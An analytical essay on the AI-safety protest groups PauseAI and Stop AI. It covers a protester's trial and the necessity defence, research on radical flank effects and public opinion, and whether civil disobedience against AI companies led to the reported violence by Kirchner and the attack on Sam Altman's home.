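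One serious objection to the court's argument about planning is that people can see some emergencies coming, and preparing for one does not make it less urgent. A rule that counts preparation against defendants also favours reckless protesters over careful ones. Still, it makes sense to treat preparation as evidence, because someone with weeks to prepare usually has time to try something legal.

Hsiung did win on another point. Two of the charges, conspiracy and trespass with intent to interfere with a business, required specific intent, which a person who honestly misunderstands the law may lack. A law professor and a former prosecutor had told Hsiung that the plan was lawful. The court held that he should have been allowed to tell the jury that he believed in good faith, though wrongly, that necessity justified the trespass, and it reversed those two convictions. It upheld a third, for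 refusing to leave private property, because that offence requires no specific intent and a mistake about the law is no excuse.

This could have helped Kaufmyn, since one of her charges was trespass with intent to interfere with a business. Her side had some evidence of such a belief. Stop AI had announced its plan to plead necessity weeks before the blockade, and Reichstadter had claimed a "right of necessity" at the door. Russell's testimony might have helped show that she held the belief in good faith. But there is no report that she made this argument, or that she had taken legal advice like Hsiung's. Even if the argument had succeeded, it would probably have removed only one conviction, because refusing to disperse is an offence regardless of why a person stays.

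The ruling came from the appellate district that includes San Francisco. Trial judges must follow published decisions of the Court of Appeal, so if this one was published, Begert would have needed a good reason to treat Kaufmyn's planned blockade differently from Hsiung's planned incursions.

### What an acquittal would have changed

Some people in Stop AI hoped that winning a trial would leave them free to keep blocking doors. An acquittal would have protected Kaufmyn from another trial for the same blockade, but would have done very little else.

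Juries don't give reasons, so if hers had acquitted, nobody could have said for certain whether it accepted the necessity defence, doubted a witness or felt sorry for a retired teacher. An acquittal would therefore have created no legal rule for other courts to follow, and a different jury could still have convicted Reichstadter or Kirchner over the same chain. Similarly, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to tell the jury that its civil verdict would not create precedent or bind any other case (summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft ask judge to instruct jury on Musk statements*, 2026).

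Appeal courts set binding rules, and prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. An activist would therefore normally have to lose at trial and then win on appeal to establish a right to blockade AI companies. Hsiung appealed his conviction, and the ruling on necessity left other activists worse off than before.

An acquittal also would not have stopped the police from clearing the next blockade. Each blockade is a separate event, and officers can remove people from private property without waiting for a jury's verdict. Judges can impose stay-away orders before a trial, as happened to Reichstadter.

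OpenAI could have sued the protesters as well. It was not a party to the criminal case, so the verdict would not have bound it, and in a civil case it would only need to show that its claims were more likely true than not. It could ask for damages or a court order against further blockades. There is no report that OpenAI has sued. Its losses from a blockade on a Saturday afternoon were probably small, and a lawsuit would have given Stop AI another chance to argue its case in court.

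An acquittal could still have had some informal influence. Prosecutors might have decided that similar cases weren't worth bringing, and defence lawyers could have cited it when asking another judge to allow the same argument. Because Kaufmyn was convicted, any such influence probably favours the prosecution.

### The trial as publicity

Stop AI also wanted a jury to hear about the threat of extinction, which it could achieve without winning the case. It may have succeeded, since Russell did testify, but there is no public account of whether his testimony covered extinction.

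If it did, Kaufmyn achieved what Musk could not. Russell was also an expert witness for Musk, whose case centred on OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making company. On 30 April the federal judge ruled that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios in front of that jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The two rulings wouldn't necessarily conflict, because the danger of AI is central to a necessity defence but marginal to a dispute about a company's structure.

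But Musk's trial drew a far bigger audience, including hundreds of onlookers. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that peaceful protesters gathered outside the courthouse every day with signs against AI. They reached a crowd of reporters without breaking any law. Only one news outlet came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial a few weeks later.

The District Attorney's statement on that trial didn't help her cause either, because it describes the chain, the padlock and the sidewalk but doesn't mention why the protesters were there.

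Most of the attention came in August, when she went to jail. Outlets in Britain and Israel covered the story, and the American news programme Democracy Now! broadcast a recorded message from her in San Francisco County Jail. The press was evidently more interested in the jailing of a 69-year-old teacher than in a misdemeanour trial. This supports Stop AI's belief that accepting punishment attracts attention, but not its hope that a courtroom would be the place to explain the danger.

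Kaufmyn's message was rather diffuse. In about a minute, she warned that AI systems would take control and might kill everyone, but she also blamed AI for surveillance, fascism, lost jobs, suicides, mass shootings and the killing of Palestinians in Gaza. She said the heads of AI companies don't care about other people because they expect to upload their minds and become immortal. A listener who had never heard of superintelligence would not have learned much about why it might be dangerous.

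Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* gave most of the segment to Connor Leahy of the lobbying group ControlAI. Kaufmyn's week in jail gave Leahy the chance to explain the danger carefully on national television. He explained how developers train AI systems, why nobody fully understands them and how they might come to design their own successors. When the interviewer asked about his testimony to Congress, he ended by urging viewers to contact their lawmakers.

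## Whether law-breaking protest gains or loses support

Stop AI's members accepted jail partly to get attention, but people who hear about a protest may like its cause less afterwards. They may also change their minds about PauseAI, which has never blocked a building's entrance. That would be a radical flank effect, which Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, says can either make moderates look reasonable or discredit them.

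Herbert Haines developed the idea by studying the American civil rights movement. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes his study of donations to seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, which found that white donors gave more to the moderate organisations as radical ones became prominent. The radicals may not have caused this increase, because sympathy for civil rights may have been growing anyway. Radicals also sometimes turn to disruption because moderates are already winning the public's attention. Later researchers ran experiments to separate cause from effect.

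### What experiments found

Matthew Feinberg, a social psychologist, became interested in the subject when protesters blocked his way across the Berkeley campus. He agreed with their cause but found it hard to sympathise with them, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which Americans read about protests and said how much they supported the movement. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. The causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property.

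In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five, they also supported its central cause less. They tended to see the tactics as immoral, which weakened their emotional connection with the activists and made them identify with the movement less.

In an experiment reported in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Activist's Dilemma*, conservatives who read about activists blocking the entrance to an abortion clinic became less supportive of the anti-abortion movement. Stop AI therefore can't assume that people who already fear AI will approve of a blockade. They might judge it less harshly than the clinic protest, though, because chaining a door at OpenAI on a Saturday doesn't prevent anyone from getting medical care.

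Activists may be poor judges of how the public will react. The researchers also questioned 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. These activists expected such tactics to increase public support.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested whether one group's radical tactics affect support for a moderate group in the same movement. Participants read about one group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In an experiment on animal rights with 1,116 people, support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale after participants read about radical tactics, and 5.01 after they read about peaceful ones. In a climate experiment with 1,656 people, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31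 on a 100-point scale.

Both differences are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about the radicals would rate the moderates higher only about 54% of the time. The radicals lost much more than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered the rating of the group that used them by almost a full point out of seven, about four times the moderates' gain.

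The first group's aims made almost no difference to support for the moderate group. If this holds for AI, Stop AI's sit-ins would do more than its demand that governments destroy existing models to make PauseAI look moderate. The finding also casts doubt on PauseAI US's expectation that demanding a pause will make milder measures look reasonable, but it doesn't refute it, because the experiments measured support for a moderate group and not for moderate policies.

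The radicals in these experiments went much further than Stop AI has. The animal rights group blocked traffic and the entrances to meat producers' offices, but it also doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails and in some cases advocated violence. The climate group threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. A quiet sit-in might produce a weaker contrast. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which the researchers acknowledge made a contrast more likely.

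### The survey on Just Stop Oil

The best-known evidence from a real campaign concerns Just Stop Oil, the group Stop AI mainly models itself on. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab, a British research group, surveyed 1,415 people just before and just after the protests, and published the results in Nature Sustainability in 2024. Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

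The rise is equivalent to 2.02 million people, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund has an interest in the result because it pays for disruptive climate protests and has helped to fund Social Change Lab.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the blockade caused the rise, because the annual United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time. The researchers therefore compared individuals, and found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also warmed more to Friends of the Earth. These people did not become more supportive of climate policies, as they might have if the summit had caused both changes.

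This is a reasonable argument, but it explains only part of the rise. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points of extra support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would correspond to about 0.02 points of extra support, but average support rose by 0.06. Even if the whole link is causal, greater awareness accounts for only about a third of the increase. That would be roughly one percentage point of the headline 3.3.

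The survey may also have created some of the contrast by asking about both groups together. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Protest movements* objected more generally that people in such surveys may give the answers they think the researchers want.

### Later studies of climate protest

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered French experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people. It tested reactions to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. The office occupation is the closest of these to Stop AI's sit-ins and seems to have been the mildest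 of the disruptive actions, so it probably caused one of the smallest losses of support.

*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes two smaller experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, that had more favorable results for the climate movement. Participants thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but the researchers found no sign that participants turned against the movement as a whole.

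*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments with different results. In the first, 485 people in Britain read about a dispute over university catering, and the presence of a violent group raised support for a peaceful one. In the second, 455 Americans read about protests against fracking, and the contrast between the groups mainly made the violent one less popular. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics, so Stop AI's blockades may have the most effect on the people PauseAI hopes to recruit.

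Political loyalties can also determine the direction of the effect. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. When coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation rose, comments at left-leaning outlets became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future within about a month, while those at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Neither pattern lasted over longer periods. People who comment on news articles are an unusual group, but this political divide could matter to PauseAI, which wants support from every party.

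Nearly all these studies find that disruption makes the disruptive group less popular. Their findings vary much more on how it affects the cause, and any benefit to moderates is small and inconsistent.

### Attention against approval

James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, thinks experiments are biased against disruptive protest. Researchers make sure every participant reads about the protest, whether it is a march or a blockade. Outside the laboratory, far more people hear about a blockade than a march, so the blockade could have a larger total effect even if it persuades each person less.

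Just Stop Oil's press coverage supports the first half of this argument. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group's small protests in April 2023 got more coverage than a lawful climate march in London that was at least a hundred times larger. But if a blockade makes each viewer slightly less sympathetic, a larger audience increases the total loss of sympathy. Ozden's argument works only if the attention itself does some good, for instance by making people who are already worried treat the problem as urgent.

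Just Stop Oil's record on winning support is mixed. The number of articles a month mentioning oil and gas licences, the subject of its demand, rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August. But when Berglund and his colleagues surveyed 250 people in July, 83% had heard of the group and only 17 of the 250 could describe its demand fairly accurately. Public opinion moved against a ban on new licences that summer and later moved back. The researchers blame the shift against a ban on the government's campaign for the licences rather than on Just Stop Oil, and conclude that the group's effect on opinion was neither helpful nor counterproductive.

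Any backlash may also be brief. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests could reduce sympathy for the cause in the short term, but cited other research by the Lab suggesting that this backlash doesn't last.

Lawful protest may not change many minds either. *Social movements and public opinion in the United States* covers 14 movements between 2017 and 2022. Their protests produced a lot of internet activity but, apart from the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's murder, had little effect on political attitudes. PauseAI's guide to organising protests therefore seems optimistic in saying that they often shift public opinion.

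### Nonviolent campaigns against governments

Stop AI also relies on Erica Chenoweth's work with Maria Stephan. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. This is a good reason to avoid violence, but it doesn't help to choose between PauseAI and Stop AI, because both are nonviolent and Chenoweth and Stephan didn't compare lawful with unlawful protest.

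The campaigns were also mass movements that wanted to overthrow a government, end an occupation or create a new state. They often won when soldiers, officials or business leaders stopped cooperating with the people in power. OpenAI also depends on cooperation, mainly from its engineers, investors, customers and suppliers. A similar campaign against it would try to persuade these people to stop cooperating, and chaining the doors of a closed office puts little pressure on any of them.

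Chenoweth and Kurt Schock later studied whether armed groups helped or harmed the nonviolent campaigns alongside them. They found no significant effect, as Dasch and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. This finding is also a poor guide to Stop AI's effect, because Stop AI is unarmed.

### Whether the findings apply to AI protest

Radicals can change people's opinion of moderate groups only if people have heard of the radicals. By the end of the M25 protests, 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas Stop AI had struggled to gain traction even in San Francisco. Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI either, while half the British public already supported the goals of Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab itself warned that moderates may benefit only when the movement is large and its groups are clearly distinct.

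In AI protest, the difference between moderate and radical groups isn't very clear. "PauseAI" and "Stop AI" sound like two names for one campaign, and even someone who followed AI safety blamed PauseAI for a disruption by Stop AI. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit to moderates could shrink or even reverse if opponents convince the public that the groups are the same. Opponents do try this, as when a British minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

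The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much confusion could matter. Suppose a blockade moves onlookers who can tell the groups apart 3 points towards PauseAI on a 100-point scale, while those who can't move 5 points away. If *c* is the share who confuse the groups, the average change is:

3(1 − *c*) − 5*c* = 3 − 8*c*

This is zero when *c* is 3/8, so PauseAI loses support once more than 37.5% of onlookers confuse the two groups. If 20% confuse them, it gains 1.4 points, and if half do, it loses a point. People who never hear about the blockade reduce the average effect but don't change the 37.5% threshold. The 3-point gain is close to what Simpson and colleagues found in their climate experiment, but nobody has measured the loss or how many people confuse the groups.

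PauseAI could try to reduce the confusion by publicly distancing itself from Stop AI. Simpson and colleagues think this might increase the benefit to moderates. PauseAI US has already said that it doesn't work with Stop AI. But a commenter under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* doubted that any disclaimer could stop PauseAI and PauseAI US from sharing a reputation without a name change. Those two names are more alike than PauseAI's and Stop AI's, but someone who reads only a headline about a blockade won't see a disclaimer from either organisation.

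PauseAI also differs from the moderate groups in the studies because its demand is radical. The moderate climate group in Simpson and colleagues' experiment wanted to educate the public and lobby governments, not halt an industry. Someone who thinks a worldwide pause is absurd may not care that its supporters obey the law. The experiments didn't test this, because the researchers varied the other group's aims but never the moderate group's.

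### Research on AI campaigns

No published study seems to have tested how people react to a blockade of an AI company. Social Change Lab wrote, when seeking funding for a project on AI campaigning, that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people around AI governance, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its planned experiments would compare messages about different harms, but would not compare marches with sit-ins.

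*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes the resulting trial. In March 2026, researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

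The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reached a similar conclusion from a test with 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

These results suggest that PauseAI and Stop AI may lose more potential supporters by talking about extinction than either would gain by changing its tactics. They also make Stop AI's newer, broader message look better. Kaufmyn's diffuse statement from jail may have worked better as a recruiting speech than as an explanation of superintelligence. But a message that attracts few volunteers can still persuade politicians. According to the forum post, ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

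### Turnout and coverage in 2026

Several groups besides PauseAI and Stop AI held AI protests in 2026, so neither can claim all the crowds.

| Event | Organisers | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| London march, February | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak |
| Press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, San Francisco, 1 June | Stop AI | About 20 |
| San Francisco march, 11 July | Probably Stop the AI Race | Hundreds |
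| Sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office, 10 August | Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT | More than 30, with 13 arrests |
| "Freeze AI Now" rally at OpenAI, San Francisco, 20 October | Irreplaceable | About two dozen |

According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the day in London, including those at a discussion after the march. One of Pull the Plug's founders also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, the climate group whose members have mentored Stop AI. People with a background in civil disobedience can evidently organise lawful marches too.

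Hunter's photographs in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) show marchers behind a large "Stop the AI Race" banner, which is also the name of a separate campaign. Others held a giant "Pause AI" sign outside OpenAI. PauseAI US's supporters may well have been there, but the sign doesn't show that the group organized the march.

Obeying the law doesn't guarantee a large turnout. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, organised a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Its lawful October rally at OpenAI, part of that walkout, drew fewer people than the roughly 35 who came to Stop AI's blockade there in February 2025.

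The Washington sit-in shows that civil disobedience against AI companies has spread beyond people who fear extinction. Student protesters from Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI organisation, occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's office. They had a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and signs saying "OpenAI bought my Senator". One organiser spoke about jobs, drinking water and money in elections. According to Wilkins, police arrested the 13 for unlawful entry, and the sit-in was part of a campaign in more than 20 states urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

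Press coverage followed a different pattern from turnout. Only Gazetteer SF came to Stop AI's press conference, but Kaufmyn's jailing made international news. The story probably drew attention partly because of the claim that she was the first person jailed for protesting against AI, so a later jailing may get less coverage.

### Public opinion

By 2026 most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority wanted stricter rules even when told that the country might lose its lead over China as a result. In a Gallup poll in October 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

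PauseAI can use these polls to argue that a movement with most of the public on its side shouldn't risk annoying people. Stop AI can use them to argue that the public no longer needs persuading, and that blockades could turn passive agreement into something politicians notice. But wanting slower development is a much weaker position than wanting a worldwide pause, and weaker still than wanting governments to destroy existing models.

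The polls also can't show whether either group changed anyone's mind. Worry about AI was widespread before most people could have heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, and new products, job losses and companies' own warnings also affect it. In a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Protests were growing over much of that period, but it would be rash to conclude that they caused the drop.

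Turnout figures have the same weakness, because the events differed in much more than tactics. Stop AI held its press conference on a Monday morning, a few days after learning of the court date, while the much larger July march was on a Saturday. The organisers, demands and cities also varied. Another group brought half the crowd to the London march, which PauseAI helped to run.

A better test would randomly assign people to read about the same AI protest group making the same demand, either by marching past OpenAI or by blocking its door. Researchers would then ask for their views on PauseAI, Stop AI and a pause in AI development, both immediately and several weeks later. This would isolate people's reaction to the tactic, but it wouldn't show how many of them would have heard about the protest outside the study.

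## Whether civil disobedience leads to violence

Besides losing support, law-breaking protest may carry the risk that some participants go on to violence. Two episodes forced both groups to answer this charge. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder. In April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with a firebomb, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan who had posted in both groups' online forums. No conviction has been reported in either case.

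### Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Stop AI had elected a new leader that autumn, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. According to Morgan, Hall wanted the group to talk about more than extinction, because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat. He stormed out of a planning meeting in November, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner also told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

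Stop AI gave its own account in a statement that circulated with WIRED's report. Members met Kirchner later the same day, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. The group kept him from getting the money, expelled him and told police that he might be a danger to AI developers. Members were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November and didn't think he posed an immediate threat. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked, with no sign of him. Stop AI also took steps to warn security staff at the main AI companies.

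Shortly before 11 am that Friday, police received an emergency call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside and sent them three pictures of the suspect. It told anyone leaving to take off their badge and avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of OpenAI's security team said there was "no indication of active threat activity".

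It is unclear what the threat was. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people", and police said over the radio that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said only that Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon, and that the group knew of no specific threat. In Transformer's summary, the victim had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons, which goes further than Stop AI's statement. According to Morgan, a Stop AI member called the police as a precaution, and this led to the lockdown. OpenAI may therefore have been reacting to Stop AI's own warning, which perhaps became more definite as people passed it on. Another caller could also have known something that Stop AI didn't.

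Kirchner's bicycle and camping gear were missing from his house, which suggests he left deliberately. Friends said he had been under a lot of stress and was consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. Kaufmyn could tell he was depressed and wanted to help him, but found him "very guarded". He was still missing in June 2026. There is no later public report that he has been found, and no report that he has attacked anyone at an AI company.

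City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, was critical of Stop AI but gave it credit for alerting police and publicising Kirchner's disappearance. However, Stop AI had ended its statement by telling Kirchner that it cared about him, then adding, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner might hurt them.

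### Whether Reichstadter is still in Stop AI

On 14 April 2026, Stop AI wrote on X that it had removed both of its founders in 2025. Seven weeks later, Guido Reichstadter, one of the founders, spoke at the group's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. Gazetteer SF described him as "currently affiliated" with Stop AI.

The court case is the most likely explanation. Reichstadter left amid internal disputes, but Morgan writes that he kept some ties to Stop AI, including legal ones, because he and another member were awaiting trial over the same blockade. He had chained the door that Kaufmyn was on trial for blocking, so he had a good reason to be there whether or not he was a member. A reporter who saw him at the group's microphone could reasonably call him affiliated. The accounts that he "left" and that he was "removed" may also describe the same dispute.

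Stop AI made its claim in a post about its commitment to nonviolence, four days after the attack on Altman's home. There is no report that Reichstadter ever threatened or hurt anyone, but readers of the post could easily conclude that Stop AI had removed both men for being violent. Inviting Reichstadter to speak was compatible with a commitment to nonviolence, though it makes his removal look less final than the post implied.

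### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman and threw a firebomb at Altman's home early on 10 April, setting an outside gate alight. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, tried to break in and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt. Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying a document that opposed AI and listed executives and investors. One section was about "our impending extinction", according to the Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

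He faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His lawyers blame an acute mental health crisis, and one called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026).

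The prosecution replies that Moreno-Gama had prepared for weeks. Both sides could be right, since someone who is seriously ill can still make plans. Judge Kenneth Wine took roughly this view in May, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill", but refused to release him, finding that the violence and the long preparation made him a danger to the public.

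ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers the latest reported hearing, on 8 July. The court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which would mean treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyer said the defence wasn't pursuing diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. There is no report of what happened at that hearing.

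PauseAI has described the attack as the act of a "lone individual", but in June police weren't sure that Moreno-Gama had acted alone. According to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, and thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and there is no report that police have charged anyone else.

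### His posts in the groups' forums

On PauseAI's Discord server, Moreno-Gama called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. His tone hardened over time, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, and in December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." By "act" he could have meant violence or something legal, such as writing to Congress. A moderator warned him about one of his messages, but PauseAI's statement didn't say which. He posted about once every three weeks on average, so he was not a prominent voice on the server.

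When PauseAI banned him after the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual, but PauseAI stopped this once it realised that investigators might need them. Elmore stressed that the Discord server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising, and said he "didn't get any further in onboarding". OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior".

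He had less contact with Stop AI. According to the group, he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he never posted again. His most explicit known remark came in an exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. KRDO reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

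Both groups condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, nevertheless called him a "PauseAI member" and described the attack as the predictable result of an ideology. The label is misleading because Moreno-Gama never came to an event or held any role, though it has some basis, since PauseAI lets newcomers join through Discord.

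### Talk of extinction

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames the activists' message. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even when nobody calls for violence. She cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time humanity may have left, though she accepted that Elmore never advocates violence.

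John Sherman, the podcast host who interviewed Elmore in the film, had gone further elsewhere. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety hired him in 2025 and soon parted ways with him, after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. Saying that is much worse than warning people about extinction, and a group can forbid it without softening its warnings.

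Both cases fit Weiss-Blatt's theory to some extent. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about impending extinction, and Kirchner was afraid for his sister. People close to Stop AI also suspected that fear had harmed Kirchner. Kaufmyn worries that anxiety about catastrophe led to Kirchner's disappearance, and Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. They had no motive to discredit the movement, so their worry deserves more weight than Tan's.

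But Kirchner wasn't worried only about extinction. He had also said that life would be "not worth living" if AI took over people's jobs and scientific discoveries. Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he suffered from psychosis and began seeing a psychiatrist two months before the attack. Someone that ill might have fixed on another frightening idea if he had never heard of superintelligence, though nobody can know. People can also turn violent over AI for more ordinary reasons. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, an unknown person fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note that read "no data centers".

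The theory also applies to far more people than the activists. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the AI companies have given similar warnings to much larger audiences, and almost nobody who heard them has attacked anyone. The warnings might still make violence slightly more likely, which matters because a single attacker can kill someone. But if the danger is real, staying silent about it also does harm. Avoiding false certainty, such as the Stop AI organiser's 99% chance of extinction, is more practical than silence. PauseAI would do well to avoid it too, since the theory applies equally to people who march and people who block doors.

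Émile Torres, one of Stop AI's best-known supporters, had given a similar warning about the AI safety community in 2025, writing that nobody should be surprised if its members started talking about using force. Torres mostly blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Later that year, Torres denounced the actions of Stop AI's co-founder.

### Law-breaking as a first step

Another theory is that people who break the law in protest may find it easier to turn to violence once they have defied the police and faced charges, especially if their blockades achieve nothing. Nobody prominent seems to have argued this at length about AI protest. PauseAI US came close in November 2025, when it responded to the news about Kirchner by recalling that it had refused to let him chain himself to OpenAI's doors. But it was distancing itself from him, and didn't claim that civil disobedience had led to violence.

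Kirchner's history fits this theory. He had joined several blockades before he allegedly gave up on nonviolence, and he was due in court on the day he vanished, so the prosecution may have added to the strain. But the last blockade he is known to have joined was nine months earlier, and his quarrel with Hall was about the group's message and money. He had also wanted more forceful protests before Stop AI existed, so the group may have attracted a man already inclined to escalate.

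Other people in Stop AI broke the law at least as readily without becoming violent. Reichstadter has a much longer record of civil disobedience and went to jail over a stay-away order, and Kaufmyn served a sentence. Neither is reported to have hurt anyone.

The theory doesn't explain Moreno-Gama's case, since he isn't known to have joined a blockade or even a lawful march. His lawyer said he had no criminal history, attended community college and worked at a pizzeria.

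### Nonviolent protest as an outlet

Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI drew the opposite lesson from the attack, arguing that nonviolent organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. PauseAI says much the same about its own work. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, gave Goldman some historical support for this view. He said the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who objected to how new machines were disrupting their lives, turned to violence after nobody listened. If he is right, protest may keep people peaceful only as long as they think someone might respond.

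Kirchner is difficult for Sizemore to explain, because he helped create the outlet and led its protests but still allegedly turned to violence. Sizemore could fairly say that Moreno-Gama, who had two groups to choose from but did little more than post messages, never tried the outlet. But this suggests that it doesn't reach some of the people who most need it. Any successes would also go unnoticed, because a person who joins a sit-in instead of attacking someone doesn't make the news.

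Another advantage of organised groups is that members can notice when one of them is in trouble. Hall heard Kirchner renounce nonviolence, and Stop AI told the police within days. Nobody in either forum knew Moreno-Gama that well. The moderators who dealt with him had only a username and a few ambiguous lines to judge him by.

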